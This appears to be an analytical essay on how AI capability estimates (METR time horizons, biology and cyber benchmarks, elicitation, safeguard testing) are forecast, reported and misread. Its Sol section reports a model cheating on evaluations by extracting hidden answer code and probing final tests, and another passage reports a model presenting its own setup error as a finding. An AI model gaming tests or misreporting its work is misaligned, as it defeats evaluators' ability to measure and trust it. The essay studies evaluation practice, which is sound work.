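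Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's general ability on METR's tasks without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of growing ability even where its hours and minutes are inaccurate. This is reassuring for comparing models, but less so for forecasting when AI will do a month's work. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising at the same rate beyond the longest tasks in the suite.

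Even an unbiased record of the past can support very different forecasts. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable models to METR's data. All four matched the past about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. Kwa gives an example from a forecasting model by the AI Futures group. Changing the setting that controls how much growth speeds up moves the predicted arrival of the first fully automated coder between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data for choosing the right value.

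The bias may also be growing in forecasts of ordinary work rather than benchmark tasks. A constant gap of 33 times, the figure Naam calculated for OpenAI, would amount to a delay of about 18 months at the current doubling time. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because the horizon for OpenAI's real internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated horizons did. If he is right, a forecast of real work based on the benchmark trend will have the wrong slope as well as the wrong starting point. But some of the widening could come from the extrapolation.

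### Forecasts that feed safety decisions

Governments and companies use forecasts to prepare for dangerous systems, and being late could be much worse than being early. This is a reason to add caution when they use the forecast, not to build it into the forecast itself. In January, a software company planning its hiring might have used Cotra's median of 24 hours. A government for which a low estimate was nine times as bad as a high one should have prepared for her 90th percentile, about 52 hours on the lognormal curve. If Cotra had published 52 hours as her forecast, the company would have planned for the wrong year and nobody could have scored her fairly. METR likewise added caution only at the end of its projection for OpenAI's models.

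If the March guess was right, preparing for 52 hours would still have been inadequate, because the January forecast was too low or too narrow. The remedy is a better forecast. If half the results over many questions come out above a forecaster's 80th percentile, planners should first treat that percentile as her median, then choose the percentile to plan for based on how bad each kind of error would be for them. A fixed extra margin would be harder to justify, since they would have to guess its size and would still be adding it after she had corrected her forecasts.

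This remedy depends on having results to check. Rare catastrophes provide very few results, and a successful warning can prevent the event it predicted, making an honest forecaster look alarmist. Someone who thinks the public is complacent could exaggerate such a risk for years before scoring revealed it. Planners can at least ask the same forecaster to predict results that arrive every few months, such as new models' time horizons, and check whether the errors are mostly in one direction.

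## How readers are misled when one kind of estimate is reported as the other

Most people who use a capability estimate never read the evaluation behind it. They see the number on a chart, in a headline or in a company's summary, often without the evaluator's caveats. A planner who mistakes a safety team's cautious figure for a best guess may prepare for the wrong year, and an official who mistakes a low test score for a model's limit may approve something dangerous.

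### A precaution read as a finding

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections and wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Its policy required the protections for any model that had reached the threshold for dangerous capability or that Anthropic had not shown to be far enough below it. "ASL-3" therefore refers to a set of safeguards, and a model that has them may or may not have reached the threshold.

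Summaries of the decision can easily lose this distinction. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* refers to Anthropic's announcement of the model "reaching ASL-3". The next sentence gives the company's caveat, including its phrase "precautionary and provisional action", so a careful reader should not be misled. Someone who repeated only the first sentence would be reporting a finding that Anthropic had not made. Even with the caveat, one reader who commented on the article at the Effective Altruism Forum was "slightly confused" about how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had.

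According to Obsolete, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME magazine that Opus 4 had done better than earlier models at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons. This comparison doesn't show whether Opus 4's help would make much difference to a novice, though TIME's readers had some reason to assume it would. OpenAI's decision about ChatGPT agent two months later was easy to misread in the same way. Transformer's headline, "OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent", was accurate, but someone who saw only the headline could easily think that OpenAI's tests had detected the danger.

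The mistake can distort a forecast. The evaluator in the earlier example has a median estimate of 8 hours for a model's time horizon and sees a 6% chance that it is above the 24-hour threshold. If the burden of safeguards is small enough, the developer should add them. A forecaster who reads that precaution as a finding that the model has crossed the threshold will credit it with at least 24 hours, three times the evaluator's median. If horizons double every six months, the median will take another nine and a half months to reach 24 hours, so a forecaster who dates the crossing from the precaution will probably be too early by about that long.

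Governments that rely on the forecast may then spend money too soon. The developer may suffer later if it finds that the model was below the threshold and lifts the safeguards, because people will think it is withdrawing a warning. A company that expects this has a reason to avoid precautions, or to take them quietly, and outsiders would then bear the risk. Some readers will make the opposite mistake and take "not yet determined" to mean that the danger is remote. Anthropic's statement doesn't support that reading either, because it gives the model's "clearly superior performance" over its predecessor as the reason Anthropic could not rule out needing the safeguards.

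### A demonstrated lower bound read as a maximum

Companies also publish test scores to support claims that a model is not dangerous. Readers who see a score next to the word "safe" will naturally take it as the most the model can do, when it is only a lower bound on the model's capability.

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would have put them at its High level. It published results from four biology tests of its o3 model. o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of them, and OpenAI described the fourth as close to saturation, meaning that scores were near the top of the scale. These results do not look like evidence that o3 lacked the ability, and OpenAI did not explain why it thought o3 was still below the threshold or what result would have changed its mind. Google DeepMind concluded that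 Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consistently or completely help people through the hardest stages of making a weapon. It published results from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison.

Both companies may have been right. Answering written questions is much easier than laboratory work, and they had other evidence, such as open-ended sessions with experts. But nobody outside could reach the conclusion from the published scores. A warning can also disappear between reports. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it wrote that the model's results on LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, had become too high for the test to rule out danger. Its report on the Claude 4 models listed their LAB-Bench results as below the threshold and did not repeat the warning.

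How much a lower bound understates capability depends on elicitation, and the effect can be very large. Anthropic ran two models on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The older model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.21, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24. METR had already obtained a score of 0.51 from the older model on the same tasks. The gap between Anthropic's and METR's scores for the older model was ten times the gap between the two models in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but did not explain why. If a company had set a threshold of 0.4 (an invented figure), the older model would have been below it by Anthropic's score and above it by METR's.

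Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, based on single attempts. It later recalculated the score with several attempts per task and got about 0.72. A reader who saw only the first figure would think the model was very bad at AI research. Both figures are legitimate, but a safety team that wants to know whether AI could speed up research should use something closer to 0.72, because a researcher can often run a model several times and keep the best result.

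News reports can mislead readers by presenting an open question as a known limit. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, describes a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Quinn, reporting on the results for the news site Digit, correctly wrote that AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. But the line under the headline said that the model "struggles more" with complex attack chains in the real world. A newer version of the same model later completed Cooling Tower, a simulated network that no earlier model had completed. A security team that had postponed repairs because it read that the model "struggles" would have had less time than it thought.

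A high score is also a lower bound when the test has no harder problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws in browser code into working attacks. OpenAI added that the model had reached the maximum the test could measure, so readers know not to treat the score as the model's limit.

### Results under good conditions read as ordinary performance

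*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, states in one passage on the Mythos announcement that the model autonomously found and exploited flaws unknown to the software's makers in every major operating system and web browser. The passage doesn't mention what the search cost or how much people helped. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who thought everything depended on those two conditions. The sceptic accepted some of the results but suspected Anthropic of hype because nobody outside the company could evaluate the model.

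Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence by separating two abilities that an attacker needs and that the announcement had combined. One is finding a flaw in software, and the other is exploiting a flaw that someone has already found.

For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which some sceptics considered just as good, was about 3 months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5. The sceptics had some evidence for their view. Several published scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than from the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April. Other comparisons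 used benchmarks on which both models already scored near the maximum.

A historian of AI progress would quote the 7-month estimate. A government planning its defences against the next such jump could reasonably use 13 months, which is the top of the 90% interval and therefore the 95th percentile. A journalist who wrote that Mythos was "up to 13 months ahead" would be presenting that cautious planning figure as the main finding.

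The evidence about finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 2.42 times its 2025 level in April and 3.62 times that level in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to organisations that used the model to secure their software. If those organisations put 3.6 times as much effort into searching and found as many flaws for the same effort as before, the count would have risen just as much without a better model.

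Reports from the organisations are mixed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though it found no new kinds of flaw. The maintainers of curl, a code library that several AI tools had already examined, reported that it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A startup called AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so this doesn't show that the small models are equal to Mythos. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models had been too. Its practical advantage probably came more from raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious.

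The distinction matters for policy. If older models can find many such flaws given enough money, the owners of unrepaired software are already exposed. An official who believes that only Mythos can find the flaws may think that restricting it keeps them hidden. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin gave a 50% chance that his own explanatory video had exaggerated the model's importance. Giving that estimate was more useful to viewers than retracting the video or defending it, because some of them had probably treated the video as settled fact.

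Benchmarks can create a similar false impression of how well models do office work. The scale of Epoch AI's combined index is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so an employer can't tell from a score whether a model can do a job. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 topped the index, yet neither met the employee standard when Hong tested them on Epoch's own work.

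*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the test, in which the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Staff grade each piece of work against a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet. A model that meets 65% of them has still failed, because a manager would reject the work or send it back. The missing 35% may also be the hardest part. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, and a person who didn't check the setup would have published a false result.

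Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores can look better than this: benchmark designers often compare new models with old ones instead of with people, they choose tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the tests. A single index can also hide differences between subjects. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. An employer who picked a programming model by the overall index would have chosen the one that scored lower on software engineering.

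The work test has a bias in the other direction. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The average therefore leaves out some work that models can do. If Epoch keeps removing tasks as models master them, the average could stay at 65% for years while AI takes over more of the job. An employer can use the current score to decide whether the remaining tasks still need people, but a forecaster would need the removed tasks too.

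### A scoring choice hidden inside one number

In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the final test would check.

METR then had to decide how to score these runs, and the result depended almost entirely on that decision.

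| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | |

Each way of counting the runs in which Sol cheated depends on a guess about what it would have done otherwise. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at a set of long tasks, succeeding honestly in 4, failing honestly in 6 and cheating in 10. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, which is right only if it could not have honestly solved any of the tasks where it cheated. The rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, which assumes it could have solved them all. Leaving out the cheating runs gives 40%, which assumes the tasks where it cheated were no harder for it than the others. Models may well cheat more when they are stuck, in which case 40%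 is too high.

If reviewers caught all the cheating, the honest rate in this example must be between 20% and 70%. Extra successes on short tasks can lower a fitted horizon, so the horizons in the table are not strict limits like these. In Sol's case, leaving out the cheating also removed all the data from several long tasks that would have been especially informative. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

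At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, going from 11.3 to 270 hours would take about 16 months. A reader who sees only one of these numbers could misjudge the model by more than a year of progress without knowing that a scoring choice caused the error.

None of the three figures suits a safety gate for automated AI research. The 11.3 hours counts every task on which Sol cheated as a failure, so it errs low, which is the more harmful direction for this decision. The figure of more than 270 hours errs high because it counts those tasks as successes. A weak model that found all the hidden answers would also get an enormous horizon, although it couldn't solve real research problems that way. METR also considers its tasks unreliable in that range. It judged Sol to be below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement because OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested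 that the model was not far beyond its rivals. The cheating is itself evidence about a different danger, that a model will evade its restrictions, and a time horizon alone would leave that evidence out.

The 11.3-hour estimate is the best figure for a trend because METR scored earlier models by the same rule. But counting cheating as failure lowers the horizon more for models that cheat more. If newer models keep cheating more often, a forecaster who uses the standard scores will underestimate growth. The forecaster could leave Sol out, or fit the trend with each figure, 11.3 and 71 hours, to see whether the forecast changes much. It would be better for METR to close the loopholes and rerun those tasks. METR thinks the prompts in its scaffold and the exact wording of its instructions may also affect how often models cheat.

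METR wrote that it did not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement, and journalists reported this well. eWeek began with the effect of the scoring rules, and Transformer's headline was *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Transformer still used the 11.3-hour figure to compare Sol with other models, describing it as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and less impressive than Claude Mythos. METR did not claim this ranking, but it may be all that some readers remember.

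Companies' own comparisons contain similar choices. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, it reported that the model scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work called Agents' Last Exam, at about 5% of the cost. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6.2系列* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI noted that Fable's leaderboard score left out nine tasks that a fallback model had completed. A customer who buys Fable also gets the fallback model's answers, so she would want those tasks included in the score. A researcher comparing the two models should leave them out for both.

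The cost figure also depends on which Fable setting Astra is compared with. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, assumes that OpenAI's chart shows Fable at its most expensive setting. On a separate index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Fable leads at that setting and ties with Astra at the next one down. A buyer who used Fable at the cheaper setting would save less by switching to Astra than the 5% suggests.

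### What a report should state

A report could prevent most of these mistakes by stating the target quantity, the effort put into elicitation, a central estimate with its interval, any upper-bound estimate with its percentile and assumptions, and the decision each number is for. METR's summary for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max comes fairly close, because it gives the point estimate with its interval and names the two dangers METR was assessing.

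A company might publish the following about an invented model called Kestrel. The added entry on safeguards matters only when a developer relies on them.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | The length of software task, in working time for an expert new to the project, at which Kestrel succeeds in half of single attempts. It works alone with a command line and internet access, and has no refusal training. |
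| Elicitation | Two engineers spent three weeks tuning the scaffold on 30 practice tasks. They did not train the model further. Its success rate was still rising slowly when runs reached their text limit. |
| Central estimate | The median is 8 hours, with a 95% interval from 2 to 32 hours. Reviewers found cheating in nine runs and scored them as failures. Scoring them as successes gives 11 hours. |
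| Upper-bound estimate | 38 hours, the 95th percentile of what the horizon could be by the next test on 1 June. This assumes that better tools will raise it by half before then. It makes no allowance for thieves who steal the weights and retrain the model. |
| Safeguards | Testers got past them on 3 of 60 forbidden tasks. The 95% interval for the failure rate is 1% to 14%. |
| Decisions | Use 8 hours to compare models or forecast. The company uses 38 hours to decide on safeguards, which it adds above 24 hours because it considers a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Neither figure is a maximum. |

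Readers can check the 38-hour estimate. Better tools would raise the median from 8 hours to 12, and with a lognormal belief this uncertain, the 95th percentile is 3.2 times the median. A reader who disagrees with the company and thinks a miss is only four times as bad as a false alarm should use the 80th percentile, about 22 hours, and would not add the safeguards. That reader could not have worked this out if the company had published only the 38 hours.

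The statement would also make it harder to misreport the decision. A journalist who wrote that Kestrel can do 38-hour tasks would contradict the table, and so would a company spokesman who called 8 hours the most it can do. According to the entry on elicitation, more text per run would probably raise the score. The entry doesn't include the size of the increase, which a company should add if it knows.

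### Results before and after safeguards

The separate entry for safeguards follows a proposal by Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. They want companies to test both a version of the model that refuses nothing and the version customers get, and to report both results.

Scores measured with safeguards and scores measured without them can each mislead when reported alone. Suppose two models both score close to zero on dangerous tasks after their developers add safeguards. One lacks the ability, while the other has it but refuses to use it. Releasing the weights of the incapable model might be safe, but people who downloaded the capable one could train away its refusals. Readers who saw only the scores from before the safeguards were added would know which model was capable, but not whether the public could get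 at the ability. Bowen and colleagues note that even the tests with safeguards give only a lower bound on possible harm, because attackers keep finding new jailbreaks.

Few of the company reports reviewed gave results both with and without safeguards. Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with safeguards, although it let customers retrain two versions of the model, which could remove those safeguards. Meta published one sentence on Llama 3.1's ability to help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and didn't make clear which version it had tested. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version of its models without specifying how often that version refused. OpenAI did best, with detailed results for its o1 model both before and after safeguards.

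Their proposal would clear up confusion about which quantity is being estimated, but a company could follow it and still leave out intervals, scoring choices and its reasons for a decision. STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, covers more of this. Developers who follow it describe what they tested, how they ran the test and how the results affected their decisions. OpenAI's account of o3 would have fallen short on the last point, because it gave the scores and the conclusion but not the reasoning that connected them.

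### Lost caveats, cherry-picking and misuse

Critics of longer reports can fairly object that readers will drop the caveats anyway. Anthropic explained its precaution in plain language, and people still said the model had reached ASL-3. Coverage of Sol suggests that journalists are more likely to report caveats when the evaluator makes them the main result. METR refused to endorse any single number, so journalists had to report that the three differed. These are only two cases, but they suggest that the caveat belongs in the label. "Precautionary ASL-3" would have been harder to misquote than "ASL-3" with an explanation elsewhere.

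Publishing two numbers also makes cherry-picking easier. Kestrel's developer could mention 8 hours to a regulator and 38 to investors. Mowshowitz says companies already choose the benchmark charts that make them look best. But a company that publishes one number can cherry-pick too, by choosing the scoring rule or the number of attempts before anyone sees the result. Google DeepMind's 0.15 and 0.72, for example, came from the same test. When both figures are public, an outsider can at least catch a company that uses the low one for safety and the high one for sales. It helps if the company states before the test which figure it will use for which decision.

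The objection about misuse is more serious, because an attacker could use the prompts and tools that draw out a dangerous ability, or a list of the tasks on which safeguards failed. Bowen and colleagues propose that companies give full results to approved government bodies and publish less, but at least say whether a model crossed each threshold. This keeps the details confidential, but the public has to trust the people who see them. With Sol, as with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the public also had to trust OpenAI, which could have blocked METR from publishing conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information.

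Much of what readers need can be published safely. An attacker learns little from the fact that two engineers spent three weeks on Kestrel's scaffold, or that its 95th percentile is 38 hours. But the 3 failures in 60 might encourage him to keep trying. The company could give that figure to a regulator and publish only whether the top of its interval, 14%, is below a limit the regulator set before the test.
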